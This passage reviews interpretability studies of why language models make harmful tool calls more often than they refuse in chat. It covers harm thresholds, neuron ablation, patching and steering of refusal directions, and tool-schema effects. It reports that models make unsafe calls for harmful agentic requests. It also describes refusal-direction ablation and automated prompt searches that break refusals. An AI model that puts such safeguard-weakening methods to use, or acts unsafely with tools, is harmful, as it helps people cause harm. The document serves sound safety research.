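At the same harm reading, the models refused less often with tools than in chat. In chat, they refused most harmful requests however low the reading. With tools, they seldom refused below a certain reading and usually refused above it. Rodríguez and colleagues treat the reading at which refusal reaches 50 percent as a threshold, and it was higher with tools in every model. Among the third of requests with the lowest readings, refusal was 43 to 98 percentage points higher in chat than with tools. The difference shrank among the third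 with the highest readings, though not by much in Llama-3.1-8B, which refused few requests of any kind when told to act.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose harm readings run from 0 to 10 and the chance of refusal is

$$P(\text{refuse}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-3(h - \tau)}},$$

where $h$ is the reading and $\tau$ is the threshold, which is 2 in chat and 6 with tools. All the numbers are made up.

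| Invented request | Harm reading | Refused in chat | Refused with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise a grade without the teacher's approval | 4 | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Send the teacher a death threat | 8 | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

The grade request lies between the two thresholds, so the model refuses it in chat but makes the tool call when it has tools. If tools also lowered the request's harm reading to 3.5, the model would still refuse it 98.9 percent of the time under the chat threshold, so nearly all of the drop in refusals comes from the higher threshold with tools. The chat curve can look flat because both requests are far above the chat threshold.

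The general drop in readings can't have caused the threshold to rise. If tools lowered every reading but didn't change the model's behavior, the model would refuse at lower readings than before, and the threshold would appear to fall.

The chat threshold is harder to estimate. In five of the eight models, it lies below the readings of all the harmful requests tested, so its position is extrapolated. Some chat refusals may also have been unrelated to harm. A model that declines because it has no way to act would refuse at every harm reading, which would also produce a flat curve. This problem is worst for the mildest requests, where the difference between chat and tools is largest. The threshold finding is therefore most reliable for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B, whose refusal gaps held up best in the earlier checks for such refusals.

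The finding places the problem in the step from registering harm to refusing, but it fits three explanations. The threshold for refusing could be higher because the model has a prior toward making tool calls, because training taught it to refuse only in chat, or because later training rewarded it for making calls.

### Partly different neurons

Rodríguez and colleagues then asked whether the same parts of the model produce the harm signal in both settings. They looked at the MLP neurons in four consecutive late layers. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is, so its push along the harm direction is

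$$s_j = a_j\,(o_j^{\top}\hat{r}),$$

where $a_j$ is the activity of neuron $j$, $o_j$ is the vector it adds, and $\hat{r}$ is a harm direction computed from both settings together. The average of $s_j$ on harmful requests minus its average on benign ones is the neuron's contribution to the harm signal.

These contributions were very stable within one setting. In every model but gpt-oss-20b, contributions computed from separate halves of the requests had a rank correlation of 0.96 to 0.98. The correlation between chat and tools was only 0.11 to 0.45.

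To test whether this difference has any effect, the researchers picked between 200 and 8,000 neurons whose contributions leaned most towards the tool setting, and the same number that leaned most towards chat. They switched off one group at a time by fixing each neuron at its average activity on benign requests, then measured how far the final layer's harm reading fell on harmful requests they hadn't used to pick the neurons. As a control, they switched off random neurons from the same layers with similar overall contributions, to check whether losing any set of strongly contributing neurons would have the same effect.

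In all seven dense models (those that use the same network for every token), switching off a setting's own neurons lowered the harm reading in that setting more than switching off the other setting's neurons, when each group had at least 800 neurons. With 8,000 neurons, the average difference was 0.31 to 1.58 times its standard deviation across requests in the tool setting, and 0.73 to 2.48 times in chat. Switching off a setting's own neurons also had a larger effect than switching off the random neurons in every comparison.

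Some of this difference is expected, because the researchers chose neurons that contributed more in one setting than the other. The test also shows that the difference holds for new requests and persists to the final layer. The control is weaker for chat, because the researchers used one random set for each group size and matched it only to the tool neurons. They also measured the harm reading rather than refusals, so the experiment doesn't show whether these neurons affect refusals.

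The pattern didn't hold for attention heads when the researchers repeated the test with 4 or 16 heads per setting. In 8 of 28 comparisons in the dense models, switching off the other setting's heads lowered the harm reading more than switching off a setting's own heads. In 6 of 28, random heads had a larger effect than the selected ones. The two settings may share most of their heads, and other heads may make up for the ones switched off, as researchers have seen in other experiments.

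### What a harm reading shows

The strongest reason for caution is that a direction can separate harmful from benign requests without representing harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on models' activations that were over 98 percent accurate on requests like those in the training data. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with something harmless while keeping the sentence pattern, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. One Llama-3.1-8B classifier's accuracy fell from 99.5 to 20.6 percent because it labeled most of the harmless versions malicious. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless versions to change the pattern, accuracy rose to 96.0 percent. The classifiers also wrongly flagged 40 to 80 percent of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

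A direction that detects suspicious words rather than harm would also transfer between chat and tools, because the request's wording is the same in both settings. Wording could also explain the result of the team's smaller test on private information, where the harm signal looked even stronger. Qwen3-8B refused none of the improper disclosures when told to act, yet its activations separated them perfectly from benign requests. The benign requests asked for an update with no private or confidential information, and the direction may have detected that wording.

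Zhao and colleagues' results offer some reassurance that the signal at the end of the request doesn't depend only on words. There, harmless questions with alarming words were closer to the harmless group even when the model refused them. However, other questions of that kind had helped define the harmless group.

Rodríguez and colleagues at KU Leuven measured harm at the decision position, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations mainly reflect refusal. In the KU Leuven models, the harm and refusal directions were nearly parallel, with cosines at 76 to 97 percent of the highest value that measurement noise allows. Part of what the team measured as harm may therefore be a readiness to refuse that is too weak to stop the call. That would make the step-shaped curve with tools less surprising, because readiness to refuse should predict refusal. Repeating the measurements at the last token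 of the request would help settle this.

The threshold curves are also only correlations, so even a true harm signal might play no part in the model's decision to refuse.

The results also may not apply to models that write out their thoughts before acting. Rodríguez and colleagues switched off reasoning modes where they could, and a model that reasons first might use its harm signal differently. The neuron results didn't extend to gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. Its refusals fell with tools, as the other models' did, but switching off a setting's own neurons had no consistent extra effect. Because all eight models were already fully trained, the study can't show which stage of training caused the difference between chat and tools.

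### Purposes that the request never states

In the KU Leuven results, the models' activations still distinguished AgentHarm's openly harmful requests from benign ones just before the reply began. This counts against the idea that a model with tools converts such a request into ordinary operations and no longer registers the harm. The researchers took no readings after the first call, so the models could still stop registering the harm later in a task.

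Ordinary wording can still weaken refusal, and the higher threshold suggests that it has a larger effect when a model has tools. Suppose, in the invented example, that a request for fraud has a harm reading of 7, and describing it as a routine payment lowers the reading to 5. The model would refuse the original request in both settings but the reworded one only in chat. The wording and the higher threshold could therefore jointly cause some failures with tools.

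A harm direction learned from openly harmful requests may also miss other kinds of harm. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary by category. The direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, while the corresponding refusal directions averaged 0.89. In *Agent Safety From Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) studied a larger difference, between content that is harmful in itself and tool use that is unsafe only in context. For example, a user might ask an agent to review an invoice, and the agent pays it.

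To isolate unsafe tool use, one study compared pairs of finished agent runs with identical messages and actions, but with information removed from the called tool's schema in one run. Guard models, trained by other developers to label content as safe or unsafe, gave verdicts on these pairs that were no better than chance. But in up to 98 percent of pairs, the unsafe run scored higher along a direction inside general-purpose models. This accuracy fell to near chance when the same edit was made to a tool the agent never called. The direction was nearly at right angles to the one for harmful content, so a model may still have registered a problem when a content-based harm direction gives a low reading. However, the pairs cover only one narrow kind of unsafe tool use, and the models were reading finished runs instead of deciding what to do.

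Even a better direction can't help when the prompt gives no sign of the request's purpose. A request to set one field in a student's record to "A" could come from the teacher or from someone who has stolen the teacher's password. If the two prompts are identical, they produce identical activations, and no measurement at the decision position can distinguish the two users. Most of the steps that Kothamasu and colleagues gave their agents one at a time also gave no sign of their purpose.

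## Whether restoring the refusal signal restores refusal

With tools, a model still registers harm but refuses only at a higher harm reading than in chat. The signal that produces refusals might also be weaker with tools. If this weaker signal is why the model acts instead of refusing, raising it to its chat level should restore refusals. Gupta and colleagues tried this on the five open models in which they had measured the refusal gap.

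### Signal strength with and without tools

A request's signal here is its projection onto the harmful-versus-benign direction they had computed from chat prompts. They searched for the best layer between 35 and 85 percent of the way through the network, and in all five models it was near the upper end of that range.

They then compared the signal for 96 matched harmful requests in chat and with tools.

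| Model | Drop in signal with tools | *t* | Cosine between chat and tool directions | AUROC for unsafe calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 66.8 | 5.6 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.4 | 5.1 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Command-R7B | 26.4 | 9.7 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 2,902 | 4.0 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.21 | 0.86 |

The size of the drop can't be compared between models because their activations differ greatly in scale. The *t* value divides the average drop by its standard error, and chance rarely produces a value above 2. By this measure, the signal fell in every model except Llama.

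The cosines compare the chat direction with the direction computed the same way from tool prompts. In Qwen, Mistral and Gemma the two directions are similar, so tools seem to weaken the signal along a shared direction. In Llama they are almost unrelated, so measuring along the chat direction may miss a change. Rodríguez and colleagues found a similar cosine, 0.26, for the same Llama model with different prompts.

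In all five models, a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.86. The prediction was best in Llama, where tools hadn't lowered the average signal. The signal can therefore help predict which requests will lead to an unsafe call without explaining why a model makes more of them with tools.

The prediction may also reflect whether the model calls a tool more than whether the call is safe. When these models called a tool for a harmful request, the call was unsafe 73 to 100 percent of the time, so predicting an unsafe call was nearly the same as predicting any call.

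### Putting the chat value back

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the weaker signal causes unsafe calls by patching each tool prompt's signal to its value in the matching chat prompt.

Qwen3-14B made unsafe calls on about 150 of 300 harmful tool prompts. Patching prevented about 36 of these calls, or 24 percent. The model made no call in roughly 22 of these cases and made a call that broke no rules in the other 14.

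The table gives the results for all five models. The first column of figures is a percentage of the 300 prompts, and the others are percentages of the unsafe calls.

| Model | Unsafe calls before patching | Removed by patching (95% interval) | Replaced by no call | Replaced by a safe call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 50 | 24 (18–31) | 15 | 9 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 20 (12–28) | 13 | 6 |
| Command-R7B | 12 | 34 (20–49) | 29 | 6 |
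| Gemma-3-27B | 13 | 90 (79–97) | 87 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 61 | 13 (8–18) | 9 | 3 |

Four of the five models still made most of their unsafe calls after patching. When patching did stop an unsafe call, the model usually made no call at all rather than a safer one. That isn't necessarily a refusal, since the model might be asking for more details.

Patching eliminated 90 percent of Gemma's unsafe calls, an apparent exception, but there were only about 39 such calls. It left about four unsafe, turned one into a safe call and stopped the rest. Steering along Gemma's direction also cut the share of benign requests with a tool call from 39 to 7 percent, so the direction seems to affect tool use of every kind. Patching may therefore have reduced Gemma's tool use in general rather than made it more responsive to harm. This is a guess, because Gupta and colleagues report patching only for harmful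 requests.

Patching removed 13 percent of Llama's unsafe calls, even though tools hadn't lowered its average signal and there was little to restore. Overwriting the signal may disturb some calls whatever the new value is, in which case the figures for Qwen and Mistral overstate the benefit of restoring it. Patching along a random direction would have given a baseline, but the paper's random-direction control covers only ablation. Llama also made unsafe calls on 61 percent of prompts here, compared with 29 percent in the main experiment, which is another reason to treat its result cautiously.

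However, patching could miss part of the signal's effect. It changed only one direction at one layer, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that refusal may involve other directions, layers or token positions. The change may also have come too late. Gong and colleagues could control whether Qwen3-8B opened with a tool call by intervening from about two-thirds of the way through the network. Gupta and colleagues patched Qwen3-14B at layer 33 of 40, by which point the call may have largely been determined. A low recovery rate shows that this patch isn't enough to restore refusal, but it doesn't rule out a larger role for weakened refusal.

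### Steering past the chat level

Steering adds a fixed amount to the signal and can push it above its chat level. The table shows how often, in percent, the models made unsafe calls on harmful requests and any calls on benign ones as that amount increased. It leaves out amounts at which a quarter or more of the output was gibberish.

| Model | Harmful requests with an unsafe call | Benign requests with any call |
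|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 54 → 39 → 24 | 66 → 63 → 48 |
| Mistral-7B | 27 → 17 → 1 | 51 → 52 → 5 |
| Command-R7B | 12 → 4 | 42 → 40 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 12 → 4 | 39 → 7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 52 → 36 → 2 | 93 → 71 → 12 |

Mild steering was fairly selective in three models. In Mistral, it removed over a third of the unsafe calls without reducing benign tool use. It was also selective in Command-R by this measure, though the model's refusals of benign requests rose from 3 to 18 percent. In Llama and Gemma, even the mildest steering cut benign tool use by about the same share as unsafe calls, or more.

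No setting removed nearly all unsafe calls without badly impairing the model. When nearly all were removed, Mistral and Llama also lost about nine in ten of their benign calls, and half of Qwen's output was gibberish.

This happens partly because steering adds the same amount to every prompt. Suppose a model withholds a tool call when its refusal signal exceeds 6, and the signal is 4 for an openly harmful request, 2.5 for a harmful request worded as routine, and 3 for a benign request. Adding 2.5 stops only the openly harmful request. Stopping the routine-looking one requires adding more than 3.5, which also stops the benign one.

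Steering also did little to make the remaining calls safer. In Qwen, the unsafe share of calls on harmful requests fell only from 88 to 76 percent at the strongest usable setting, and in Llama it rose from 67 to 80 percent. The direction mostly affects whether the model calls a tool and has much less effect on how the model uses it.

### Whether it is a refusal direction

All this assumes that the direction controls refusal. Gupta and colleagues computed it from harmful and benign requests, so strictly speaking it is a harm direction, and its effect on refusal needs a separate test. In the standard check, from Arditi and colleagues, removing a refusal direction should barely change a model's next-token predictions on harmless prompts, with an average KL divergence of no more than 0.1.

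The table shows the divergence for each direction and the effect of removing it, in percent.

| Model | KL divergence | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 1.59 | 78 → 94 | 46.0 → 23.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.25 | 49 → 33 | 32.5 → 35.0 |
| Command-R7B | 0.04 | 68 → 33 | 12.0 → 18.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.34 | 66 → 100 | output broke down |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.28 | 71 → 59 | 45.0 → 36.0 |

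Only Command-R's direction passes. Gemma's fails so badly that removing it produced gibberish, and Gemma's chat figure in the table comes from a modified version of the direction, without the part that overlaps with the model's average activation. Some other layers in Qwen and Llama would have passed, so choosing the layer differently might have given better directions for those two models. No layer in the search range passed in Mistral or Gemma.

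If the direction produces refusals, removing it should lower refusals in chat and raise unsafe calls with tools. Command-R shows both effects. Mistral's refusals fell in chat, but its unsafe calls rose too little to distinguish from chance. In Qwen, removing the direction raised refusals in chat and reduced unsafe calls. Strengthening it also reduced unsafe calls, which is hard to explain if the direction simply turns refusal up and down.

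Removing a random direction changed chat refusals by at most 2 points, so the effects don't come from ablation in general. But another control weakens the evidence for Llama. In that test, removing the supposed refusal direction lowered Llama's refusals only from 69 to 62 percent, while removing the direction of its average activation, which wasn't chosen for its relation to harm, lowered them to 34 percent.

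Adding the direction to harmless chat requests also gave uneven results. At a strength equal to the usual difference between harmful and harmless requests, Qwen refused 33 percent of the harmless requests and Llama 24 percent, but Mistral and Gemma refused almost none. Half of Command-R's output was gibberish. Son and colleagues also found that adding refusal directions generally increased refusals, but by amounts that differed greatly between model families.

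The patching result for Command-R is therefore the most informative, because the evidence that its direction controls refusal is the strongest. Restoring the signal removed about a third of the unsafe calls, but there were only about 36 to begin with.

### A drop compared with random directions

A drop along one direction means little if tools move activations about as much along a typical random direction, as Rodríguez and colleagues found for their harm directions. For any direction $u$ of length 1, they measured the shift as

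$$d(u) = \frac{|\Delta^{\top}u|}{s(u)},$$

where $\Delta$ is the average difference between a model's activations in chat and with tools, and $s(u)$ is the normal spread of activations along $u$.

In Llama-3.1-8B, $d$ was 0.70 for the harm direction and 1.57 for the median random direction.

Gupta and colleagues reported no such comparison, so the drop they found may also be part of a general shift. Their *t* values show that the drop is real but can't show that it is specific to refusal.

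The signal can therefore weaken and still separate harmful requests from benign ones. If tools lower a harmful request's reading from 8 to 5 and a benign one's from 4 to 1, both readings fall but the gap between them stays at 4.

This reconciliation is an inference, because neither team ran the other's test on its own prompts. The results also conflict for Llama-3.1-70B, the only model in both studies. With tools, its harm reading fell for most requests in the KU Leuven study, but its average signal barely changed in the study by Gupta and colleagues. The KU Leuven team computed its direction from both chat and tool prompts, while Gupta and colleagues used only chat prompts. This could explain the conflict, since the chat and tool directions are so different in this model.

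Both studies show that a weaker signal isn't the whole cause of the drop in refusals. In one, models refused less often with tools even when the harm readings were equal. In the other, most unsafe calls remained after the signal returned to its chat level.

### Rewriting tool schemas as plain text

In a third study, *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a shift that seems more specific to refusal. They paired 400 harmful requests with minimally edited benign versions. They used chat prompts to compute a direction separating harmful requests from benign ones, then measured how well it separated new pairs as they added parts of an agent's prompt one at a time. The table gives the AUROC.

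| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Chat, lengthened to match the full agent prompt | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |
| Agent role added | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| Tool-use instructions added | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| Tool schemas added | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Schemas rewritten as plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Schemas with the meaningful words replaced by nonsense | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

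The schemas caused the largest drop in separation in every model, and length explained little of it. Their format mattered more than their content. Rewriting a schema as plain text, which kept the tool's name, purpose and arguments but removed the brackets, type labels and other structure, recovered much of the lost separation. Replacing the words with nonsense while keeping the structure recovered almost none. Pan and colleagues suggest that tool training has repeatedly paired this structure with taking action.

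They then averaged the change in Llama's activations when a schema replaced the equivalent plain text. For harmful requests, this change pointed away from refusal at every layer. For benign requests, it pointed away from refusal in the earlier layers and toward it in the later ones. The schema therefore brought harmful and benign requests closer together in the later layers, which a shift that lowered every reading equally would not do.

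Pan and colleagues and the KU Leuven control used different measures, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Pan and colleagues compared the angle between the schema shift and the refusal direction with the angles that random directions make. In a model with thousands of dimensions, random directions are nearly perpendicular to any given direction, so even a modest alignment stands out. The KU Leuven measure also divides by the normal spread of activations, so a large shift along the harm direction can look ordinary if requests vary widely along it. The two studies also compared different kinds of prompts, since both of Pan's described tools.

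Pan and colleagues next subtracted the schema shift from Llama's activations while it wrote its replies to harmful requests.

| Strength | Made a harmful call (%) | Refused (%) | Unusable output (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 45 | 47.5 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 20 | 77.5 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

When the researchers subtracted the shift at a strength of 4, most of the tool calls that disappeared became refusals rather than harmful answers in prose. This suggests that the model would refuse once something stopped it from calling a tool. The result doesn't show whether the subtraction strengthened refusal or removed a tendency to call tools that came from the schemas. The researchers don't report a control test with a random direction, and every percentage is a multiple of 2.5, which suggests a sample of only about 40 requests.

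The finding also led to a practical safeguard, SafeKeep, in which a model first judges the request with the tools described in plain text. It receives the tool schemas and acts only if it finds the request safe. Across four models on AgentHarm, average refusal of harmful requests rose from 23.8 to 70.6 percent. A version that kept the schemas during the judgment reached 45.0 percent, so describing the tools in plain text helped on average, though GPT-5.4-mini refused more with the schemas. Judging by the published averages, correct handling of benign tasks fell from about 98 to 89 percent, a drop that the paper's accuracy score partly obscures.

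### Refusals that break sooner with tools

Some harmful requests still lead to refusals when a model has tools. Rodríguez and colleagues tested how firmly by removing the refusal direction gradually:

$$x' = x - \lambda(\hat{r}^{\top}x)\,\hat{r}.$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the signal is gone, and larger values push it past zero. The experiment used only requests that a model had refused in both settings, and only values of $\lambda$ at which the model could still do benign tasks. It excluded Llama-3.1-8B because that model refused too few requests when it had tools.

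In every model where refusal broke down in both settings, it broke down at a lower $\lambda$ with tools than in chat. In chat, refusal often lasted through the whole usable range.

The higher refusal threshold with tools could produce this result by itself. In the earlier example, the invented death threat has a reading of 8, and the refusal threshold is 2 in chat and 6 with tools. If we treat the reading as the signal that ablation shrinks, removing a fraction $\lambda$ leaves $8(1-\lambda)$. The model then stops refusing with tools once $\lambda$ passes 0.25, but in chat only once it passes 0.75. Less ablation is needed with tools because the reading starts closer to the threshold, even if both refusals depend on the same signal.

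The researchers computed the direction by comparing refused with accepted harmful requests and adjusted for the average difference between chat and tools. But most of the models accepted almost no harmful requests in chat, so nearly all the accepted examples must have come from the tool setting. For that reason alone, removing the direction could disrupt tool refusals more than chat refusals. The researchers call the evidence suggestive. An automated search for prompt changes, which didn't rely on any internal direction, also broke refusals more readily with tools than in chat.

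These results show that a refusal direction can affect whether models refuse when they use tools. Lermen, Dziemian and Pimpale had already found, in *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents* (2024), that removing such a direction also reduced refusals when Llama models acted as agents. Gupta and colleagues may have seen weaker effects because their direction separated harmful from benign requests, not refused from accepted ones.

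### Longer runs and written reasoning

The measurements above were taken at the prompt or the first words of the reply. Studies that track a model's refusal signal as it acts over many steps are hard to find. The closest evidence is behavioral. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* reports that repeating the request after the last tool result restored some refusals. This could happen because the signal fades during the run and the repeated request restores it, or because the signal stays steady and the repeated request makes the model reconsider.

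Jiao and Anderson detected harm over whole runs, but they used activations from separate guard models that read finished transcripts. Their best classifier scored 86.2 out of 100 after training on six benchmarks, but 65.7 on benchmarks left out of its training. A classifier trained on one kind of run may therefore work poorly on another. To track refusal during a run, researchers could record the acting model's refusal signal each time it is about to write a reply or a call, then restore the signal to its first-turn value at a later turn and see whether the model stops.

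Models that reason in writing before they act may need a different repair. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) tested reasoning models on 100 harmful instructions that they had refused, and found that steering them away from refusal had less effect when the written reasoning stayed fixed than when the model could rewrite it. Reasoning taken from a steered run also influenced the answer after the steering had stopped. Refusal in these models seems to depend on both the activations and the written reasoning. Gupta and colleagues ran their models without such reasoning, and the KU Leuven team switched it off where it could, so restoring a single signal might do even less in an agent that reasons first.
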